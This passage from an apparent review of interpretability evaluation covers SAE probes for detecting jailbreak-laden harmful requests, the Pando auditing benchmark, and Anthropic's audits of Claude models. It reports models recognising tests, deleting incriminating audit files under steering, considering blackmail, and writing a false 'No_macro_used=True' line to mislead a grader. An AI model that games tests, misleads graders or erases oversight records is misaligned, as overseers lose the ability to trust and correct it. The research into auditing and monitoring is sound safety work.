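SAE researchers had hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, which uses the whole activation and so can more easily learn accidental patterns. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect requests with harmful intent.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

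An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

They then trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent that choosing better features could not recover.

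SAEs did help in one respect, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The researchers cleaned these up before the comparison. They point out that this biased the comparison against SAEs, since the ordinary probe benefited from the fix to a problem that the SAEs had exposed.

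Kantamneni and colleagues tested a similar hope under conditions that make probing difficult: little training data, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets but not consistently. The researchers also tested whether adding SAEs to ordinary methods improves results, which is a more useful question than which probe is better alone. If an ordinary probe is right 90% of the time, an SAE probe is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 98% of the time, so combining them well could improve accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues could not find a combination with SAEs that consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, which makes the one success of Smith and colleagues less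 distinctive.

Marks objected that experiments like these do not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might lose, because the result also depends on whether classifiers that rely on a few sensible concepts generalise better. He would find it fairer to let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. They added that a small loss would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs did not find the right concept.

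Both points seem fair, since the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAE features are real and a good deal about whether to use them for monitoring. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority because of several failures on practical tasks, not this experiment alone. Their other reasons were known technical flaws and the fact that the few successes were mostly on narrow or contrived problems.

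### Pando: when the model can explain itself

Asking the model is the simplest baseline, but in an audit it may be the least trustworthy. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that many evaluations never check how much of a hidden behaviour prompting could reveal. If prompting would reveal the behaviour, a tool that appears to read the model's internals may only be helping the investigator ask better questions. They call this the elicitation confounder. AuditBench compares white-box tools with strong black-box ones, but it does not control whether a model can explain its own behaviour.

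Zhong and colleagues planted a decision rule in each of 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model. Each copy reads a description with ten pieces of information, called fields, and answers yes or no. Depending on the scenario, it decides whether to buy a car, whether to recommend a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four fields, such as "yes if the car is used and costs less than $20,000".

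A third of the models learned to explain their true rule after each answer. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned only to answer. Each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation had 20 models, for a total of 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720.

A language model acting as the investigator received ten random descriptions with the planted model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. It wrote down its guess at the rule, and a second language model applied that guess to 90 more descriptions. The table shows the percentage of the planted model's answers that the second model predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models in each column.

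| What the investigator had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a modified gradient | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
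| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Prompting worked best when the models explained themselves truthfully. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods improved on the bare answers by about 3 to 5 points, and prompting was weaker. The gradient methods also improved on the bare answers when the explanations were true, but nobody would have needed them in that case. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any column.

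Results varied widely around the averages. When the rule used one field, investigators were right more than 90% of the time without any tool, and when it used four, every method scored between 57% and 61%. The lead also depends on how many answers the investigator sees. With three answers instead of ten and no true explanation to elicit, investigators using RelP scored about 10 points higher than those with only the answers. A white-box tool is therefore most useful when the investigator can ask only a few questions, but in a typical chatbot audit it is easy to ask many.

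RelP was better at identifying the fields than at predicting the answers. For models that had learned no explanations, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. F1 penalizes both missed fields and wrongly named ones. But gradients do not show the price at which the answer changes, so an investigator who knows that price matters still has to work out that threshold.

Zhong and colleagues also looked into why the other tools failed. RelP's score for a field depended mainly on whether the field was in the rule. The logit lens's score depended mostly on which field it was, regardless of the rule. SAE features had a similar problem, because a feature for the BMW brand is active when the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the model's output.

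### How much a tool could possibly add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can contribute. Let D be the questions and answers the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the tool's output. Then, for the best possible predictors,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the information about the model's answer that the tool's output adds to D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and a yes-or-no answer contains at most about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the tool adds no information, the limit is zero.

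The proof has three steps:

1. A predictor that gives "yes" a probability p guesses whichever answer is likelier, and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
2. The tool can help only by changing p, and the gain in accuracy is no more than the average size of the change.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average change to the square root of half the information.

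The actual gain may be far below the limit. Suppose the investigator gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the tool moves this to 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The tool has supplied information, but the investigator still guesses "yes" in every case, so accuracy stays at 80%.

The limit applies to ideal predictors, which real investigators are not. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote, without looking inside the model being studied. It scored 77.1% where there were no explanations, two points above the language model with the same answers, and 78.5% where the explanations were false, almost level with RelP. The program had an advantage because it was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, but its results still show that the language model was missing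 information in the answers it already had. A tool could raise the language model's score just by drawing attention to that information, so a measured gain of 3 to 5 points doesn't prove that the tool extracted anything new from the model being studied.

The other tools probably didn't fail for lack of tuning. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of selecting SAE features and got nearly identical results. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better investigator. The agent discarded the versions with SAE features and ended with one that scored one or two points higher than RelP.

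The setting is narrow, however. The model is small, every field has a name that appears in the input, and the investigator cannot choose its own questions. The SAEs date from before the models learned their rules, so they might not represent what changed. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training to keep the models closer to their original state, but this made no difference.

### The discovery reply

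Defenders of SAEs can reasonably object to most of these results because the researchers named the target in advance, while an SAE is meant to find things nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's team similarly considers SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better served by building a dataset. It credits SAEs with revealing, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, where the target was already clear, SAEs did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

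This reply explains why SAEs could lose to simpler methods on AxBench and at detecting harmful requests and still be useful. It doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, which has its own baselines, such as reading transcripts, grouping them by topic, or asking a language model to suggest what is odd about them. One of the DeepMind researchers said in the discussion of the negative results that it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than such methods, many of which require neither access to a model's internals nor training an SAE.

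The 2026 results mostly count against the reply. Pando is partly a test of discovery, because the investigator doesn't know the rule, and SAE features did not help the investigator find it. But the possible answers were combinations of ten visible fields, so the investigator didn't have to think of a new concept. AuditBench is a closer test of discovery, because its investigator has to work out what kind of fault to look for. Its most successful tools were all black-box, though SAEs did help with a few models. Korznikov and colleagues also found, using artificial data, that SAEs miss many features, but this matters less in a tool for suggesting problems, where one useful, unexpected finding may justify the effort.

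People also disagree about how much discovery is worth. Marks guesses that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He attributes most of the rest to cases like the one SHIFT was meant for, where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it.

A fairer test of the discovery reply would give two groups of investigators the same models and number of hours. One group would use SAEs and the other would use the best black-box methods. Each group would hand in a short list of suspected behaviours, and people who had not seen how the groups worked would check every item by experiment. Groups should lose points for wrong suspicions, because SAE features can suggest many. The SAE group's hours should also include a share of the time spent training and labelling the SAE, with a smaller share if it can be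 reused for other questions.

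## Testing on real safety and deployment problems

A company that audits a model before release has to act on the findings without known correct answers to check them against. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such audits of its Claude models, in which its researchers used interpretability methods.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the perfect score

In 2025, Anthropic's auditors tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model could delete audit files that linked its recommendations to payments it had received. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of the 100, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test, so the auditors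 couldn't tell whether it would behave as well outside a test.

They first looked at how the two models differed, using a technique called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it picks one. The technique exaggerates whatever changed between an old model and a new one:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

At α = 0, this is the new model. At α = 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and often earlier, including in one scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might recognise some tests without mentioning them.

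The auditors then tried to suppress that recognition by steering with 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts. One of these four was the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activations on "The following is a real scenario". The auditors subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations, at every token, while it worked through the tests.

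| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Google DeepMind's team later wrote that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. This overstates the result, because 8–9% was the highest of the 14 rates, and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. The direction that causes the most misbehaviour also isn't necessarily the one that makes the model behave most like it does in ordinary use.

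Lindsey has said that his team needed to tune the steering only to suppress the model's suspicion, but according to the system card, the team chose steering strengths ad hoc to get the largest observable effects without making the model incoherent. If those effects included misbehaviour, the maximum is biased upwards.

Anthropic more modestly inferred that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even under the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering, sometimes misbehaving more than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to test recognition.

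Evidence from outside the steering experiments supports the same conclusion. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the model also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the behaviour of four frontier models, including Sonnet 4.5, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. These tests have the same weakness as Anthropic's, though to a lesser degree. UK AISI's test environment was realistic enough that models couldn't reliably tell ordinary tasks in it from real use, but when asked, they could still identify the alignment tests by their content.

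### Did the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one direction subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The model may originally have recognised the test without saying so, and the steering may have removed that recognition. Anthropic also suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have made it reason worse.

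To check for general damage, the auditors steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. None produced a misaligned action. This is useful evidence, but with only ten controls, even a direction that beats them all has a p-value of 1/11 (about 0.09) under the dead-salmon paper's null-model formula, before correcting for the 14 directions tried. The auditors also did not match the strength of the four prompt-based directions to these controls, although Google DeepMind's team considers one of those four the best method in the study.

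A direction for "this is a test" might also contain some of the model's tendency to behave ethically, in which case subtracting it would weaken that tendency too. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features did not appear to encode ethics.

The team therefore also looked for a link without steering. It took 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four SAE features related to evaluation awareness predicted which answers were misaligned slightly better than chance. This supports a real but weak connection, and Anthropic stresses that the features leave most of the variation unexplained.

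Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied which control directions are worth using. They point out that two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They therefore adjust each direction until it has the same effect on unrelated prompts, measured by

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(the model's normal next-token probabilities ‖ its steered probabilities)

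where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They then compared a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in the open model Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control, using 320 of each:

- Completely random directions. None had as large an average effect as the real one. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any meaningful one, so this is an easy test to pass.
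- Random directions within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most. Again, none matched the real direction.
- Directions built from the same pairs of prompts, after randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, enough for it to fail the strict threshold that the researchers had fixed in advance.

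The failure is less damaging than it sounds. The four swapped directions that beat the real one had cosine similarities with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were largely the same direction. A quarter of all the swapped directions had similarities above 0.5. Collecting more pairs might not help, because the typical similarity depends mainly on how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average. For a direction built from only one pair, like those in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the control would be useless, because swapping gives either the original direction or its exact opposite. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities next to the p-value.

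A good set of controls for the Sonnet 4.5 result would test several rival explanations.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions that disturb the model equally | Any strong disturbance causes misbehaviour | They cause as much misbehaviour |
| Directions from pairs of prompts on unrelated subjects, such as cooking and gardening | Building a direction this way causes the effect, whatever the subject | They cause as much misbehaviour |
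| Directions for ethics, caution or careful reasoning | The test direction contains some of these | The effect disappears when researchers remove the shared part |
| The same direction, added instead of subtracted | The model breaks when anyone pushes it along this line | Misbehaviour rises either way |
| The same direction, on prompts that the model takes to be real | The direction works by some route other than suspicion | Misbehaviour rises although there was no suspicion to suppress |

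The third control, which removes the overlap between the two directions, could hide a real effect. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. If so, the overlap could be part of how test recognition works.

A smaller study shows how much such a breakdown can change the interpretation. The blog post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a direction from 270 pairs of prompts contrasting automated grading with human evaluation. Steering towards automated grading made the model more misaligned in two of three scenarios. A commenter who repeated the work compared the full direction with two components, one for who the evaluator was and one for the grading criterion. The unsteered model scored 19 on a measure of power-seeking, and a random direction raised the score to 24. The full direction raised it to 33 and the evaluator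 component to 42, but the criterion component lowered it to 13. The "automated grading" direction had therefore combined two components with opposite effects on power-seeking. The commenter described the work as rushed, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

### What happened when others tried it

According to gentic.news, Anthropic's method failed the second control in the table when a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Directions made from prompts unrelated to alignment changed the model's behaviour as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. This is a second-hand summary, but if it is right, a similar experiment on GLM-5 with only the evaluation-awareness directions would have looked like a success.

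Results on later Claude models are mixed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5, where similar steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but barely changed how often it misbehaved. This is some evidence against the idea that such steering makes any model misbehave. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution, and Hua guesses that this made the model's good behaviour depend less on recognising tests. A commenter warned that steering might instead have made the model less willing to say controversial things, so that it mentioned tests less often while still recognising them. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Claude system card in which steering with one evaluation-awareness direction raised misbehaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects.

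The effect of steering doesn't even have the same sign in every model. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks involving real data, while some other models became more compliant when steered towards awareness. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction that works on one model will have the same effect in another.

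The clearest evidence that steering can reveal a model's normal behaviour comes from a model whose normal behaviour was already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it was being evaluated, so the right result was a drop in type hints. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as it would in deployment. Because the researchers knew the right result, they could tell whether steering had uncovered a behaviour or created one, which nobody could do for Sonnet 4.5.

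### Turning activations into text

Steering is useful once an auditor knows what to suppress. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which can suggest what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about a single activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone.

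1. The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study, and shorten the one that will become the reconstructor.
2. They ask another Claude model to read many passages and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
3. They then drop the guesses and train the pair on the round trip. If h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstruction, the aim is to make the average of ‖h − R(z)‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

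After the second step, the reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations. By the end of training this reaches 60–80%.

The third step doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But this does not prove that each statement is correct. A text about the wrong Korean king may still help the reconstructor, because it indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

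### Measured and spoken recognition of tests

In one of Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

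Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this systematically by taking 50 random tokens from each response and having the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions did. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

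The any-of-50 rule makes the measure very sensitive to mistakes. If each description has an independent chance f of being wrongly marked as aware, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰. One error per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts, and one per hundred would flag 39%. The researchers estimated the background rate from transcripts of real programming work, where the method flagged 2 out of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a measured rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness by itself.

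The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the verbaliser detected awareness less often than the model stated it in writing. Those written statements gave the researchers something close to a right answer, which they had in few other places. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the relevant passage, but the verbaliser failed to detect the awareness even from tokens next to the remark.

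Nobody can observe what the model recognises, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changes when it should. It was higher on evaluations than on real use. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several differences were small enough to be chance. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it.

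The realism test seems the most convincing because it changes only the prompt. The steering test is partly circular, because adding a "this is a test" direction to an activation should make a description of that activation mention tests, whether or not the model would use the information. The researchers conclude that the measure is good for comparing conditions, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

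Simpler methods might do as well. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can read evaluation awareness from activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and steering on open-weight models, most of which almost never mentioned tests in blackmail-style scenarios. Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these approaches may also work, but they prefer their own method because a follow-up question lets the model work out something it had not noticed at the time, and a deceptive model might lie.

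### Checking the text against something else

Individual statements in these texts are often false. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports about 64% accuracy for general themes and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. These rates cover only statements about the passage the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text. The statements auditors care about most, such as those about what the model intends, cannot be checked this way, and there is no reason to assume they are more accurate.

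The researchers therefore treat the text as a source of hypotheses. They give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because true statements recur more often than false ones, and then look for confirmation elsewhere. That confirmation is much stronger in some of their examples than in others.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is the strongest case in the paper because the hypothesis was specific and the examples that confirmed it exist independently of any interpretability method.

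In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, supported this explanation. This is weaker confirmation because both methods use the same model's activations, but they use them in different ways, so they are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

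The researchers also edited the texts and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a steering direction. In a toy problem, the model was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text produced a direction that made the model give odd numbers much more often, and it worked better than a random direction. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

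The most serious case had the weakest confirmation. During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors found a training transcript in which the model was instructed not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line of code saying "No_macro_used=True". Anyone reading the code could see the broken rule and the false statement. The internal evidence added a motive, because the verbaliser's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. That reading is plausible and fits the behaviour, but someone might have guessed the same motive from the code alone, and a verbaliser that had detected only the general theme of cheating might have produced the same description.

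A blind test gives some idea of how often the method leads to the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to an automated auditor investigating a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the root cause in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder, while auditors that could use only conversation or SAEs essentially never did. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, search worked well alone and adding the method's texts didn't help further. The choice of layer also mattered, as a verbaliser trained on a later layer never mentioned the root cause.

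### Probes on live traffic

A probe that screens a chatbot's conversations for misuse produces a verdict on every conversation, so people can measure its error rates directly, which they can't do with an audit's single verdict about one model. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every conversation. In contrast, a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

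False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations. Suppose a probe flags 2,000 conversations out of a million. Reviewers read 200 of these and find that 120 involve misuse, which suggests about 1,200 real cases among the flagged ones. They also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. When a sample of n conversations contains no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.1%. That allows for almost 1,000 missed cases among the 998,000 unflagged conversations. After reviewers have read 3,200 conversations, the company can say only that the probe catches between about 55% and 100% of misuse.

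Reviewers can narrow this range by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the probe's threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The company can also have testers send harmful requests and count how many get through, but testers can try only the attacks they think of, and users may find others. Even a very low error rate on a benchmark can't replace these checks. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a study of a small Llama model, found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions presented in the same ways as the training questions, but real traffic would also present questions in other ways.

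A company that publishes an error rate for a deployed probe should say how it chose the conversations it checked, who labelled them and when. The date matters because users change their behaviour, and a developer may retrain the chatbot without updating the probe.

### Evidence when nobody knows the answer

In a release audit, nobody can look up the right answer, such as whether Sonnet 4.5 really had a misalignment rate of 8%. New models also appear only every few months, so even a perfect record would take a long time to become strong evidence. If a method gave the right verdict in five audits out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, since a method with that rate would get five in a row about 5% of the time. This also assumes that someone eventually learned the right verdict in each case.

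Developers also tend to control every part of the evaluation. Anthropic built both the natural language autoencoders and the models they were tested on. Claude models wrote the texts for the initial training, made the test prompts more realistic, judged whether the verbaliser's statements were true, ran the blind audits and graded the reports. The researchers also changed the rubric for those reports to give more credit to evidence from inside the model. They had a sensible reason, and they checked the grader against their own judgement on 22 reports before finalising it. But an outsider should make decisions like this when the change favours the developer's own method.

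A second source of evidence helps to the extent that it could have disagreed with the first. Suppose an auditor gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, and each of two checks is four times as likely to come out positive if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the checks are independent, two positive results raise the chance to 94%. If the second merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. Finding faulty training files is a nearly independent check on what a verbaliser wrote, unlike asking a second Claude model to read the same text.

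Advance predictions protect against choosing the most striking result afterwards. Before steering a model, auditors could write down which directions they will use, how they will set the strength without looking at misbehaviour, which controls must stay near zero, and what they will conclude if spoken awareness falls but behaviour doesn't change. The study of the small Llama model fixed its criteria and main layer in advance. It also required each stage to pass a simple check first, and one check caught a scoring error that would have set every accuracy figure to zero. Luo and colleagues fixed their thresholds before seeing the results and kept an unfavourable verdict that they could later have explained away. To show that their test could be passed, they also tried a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed on both models they tested.

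Outside replication is harder, because most researchers cannot read or change the activations of a Claude model. They can repeat the procedure on an open model, as the UK team reportedly did with GLM-5. This tests the method but not the original finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so others can now measure how often the texts are wrong. For an outside team to test a finding about a closed model, the developer would have to let the team run its own steering directions and controls on that model, preferably before the team had seen the developer's results.

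## Testing with the people who use the explanations

Even if outside researchers confirm that an explanation is faithful, it may not help the person who receives it make better decisions. She may ignore it or already know what it shows. It may also contain too much for her to understand. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that a list of all a model's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could understand it. Or the explanation may leave out the part she needs. A heatmap can correctly show that a model tells two animals apart by their ears without showing which feature of the ears matters.

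Comparing the explanation with the model will not reveal these failures. Somebody has to watch people make decisions with the explanation and without it.

### Designing a user study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps help its doctors to read brain scans. It needs at least three conditions, which researchers call arms. In one, doctors see only the scan. In another they also see the AI's diagnosis, and in the last they see the scan, the diagnosis and the heatmap. Then

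effect of the explanation = decision quality with AI and explanation − decision quality with AI alone

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study with these three arms, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Of the 6-point gain, 5.2 points came with the prediction, and the 0.8 points added with the heatmap were not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only arm, the study could not have separated the heatmap's effect from the prediction's.

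*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) criticises a well-known study of anaesthetists for never testing them with a model's prediction alone. The anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had both the prediction and an explanation of it. This is good evidence that the system helps, but it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

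Researchers should use the quality of people's decisions as the outcome and report it separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study in which participants saw only correct advice. In a study like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI, even a confident tone, will raise their accuracy. The study can't show whether they would also have accepted bad advice.

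User studies also need more data than people tend to expect. Researchers need about 1,250 independent decisions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

### Stand-in users and simplified tasks

Amarasinghe and colleagues have worked on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits. They complain that researchers develop explanation methods without a particular user in mind and then test them on simplified tasks, often with people paid to do small jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They distinguish five uses of explanations in public policy and illustrate them with a system that flags police officers at risk of being involved in an incident such as unjustified use of force.

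| Use | User | Example from the police system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Engineers | Noticing that the model relies on a code that investigators enter only long after an incident |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior officers | Learning which factors raise an officer's risk score |
| Deciding whether to intervene | Internal affairs staff | Accepting or overriding the flag on one officer |
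| Deciding how to intervene | Internal affairs staff | Seeing that the score reflects a run of stressful call-outs, and changing the officer's duties |
| Contesting a decision | The flagged officer | Finding a mistake in the data, or something to change |

Success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, an engineer might find it useful to learn that the model relies on "the first principal component of the arrest code", but this would mean nothing to a senior officer.

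They want a study to have a real task, a measure of success that matches the task's goal, the people who do that task, data from the same setting, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. Online workers can't replace social workers or police supervisors, because the explanation has to work with what those people already know. Benchmark data are also much tidier than an agency's records, which may combine jail bookings, ambulance call-outs and medical files from several periods.

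The measure matters because agencies can act on only a few cases. Suppose 5% of homes have a lead hazard, and 30% of the homes a model selects for inspection have one. The model is six times better than choosing at random but still wrong about 70% of the homes it selects. The agency wants explanations to help it recognise the wrongly selected homes, so that inspectors find more hazards in the same number of visits. That improvement would hardly change average accuracy over the whole city.

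Amarasinghe and colleagues rated the evidence for three broad families of method on each use. None earned the top rating, which required a well-designed study with real users that showed better outcomes. The ratings, which date from 2023 and are the researchers' own judgement, show that the benefits were unproven but don't rule them out. The objection to lay participants applies only where the intended users are specialists. An app that helps the public choose meals should be tested with members of the public.

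### The same fraud analysts, twice

Two studies of fraud detection show how much the details of the set-up can matter. A large online retailer uses a model to score every purchase for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and human analysts review most of the rest.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional analysts reviewed past purchases in three stages. In the first stage, they saw only the details of each purchase. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, they also saw the six factors that had contributed most to that score. The factors came from the attribution methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

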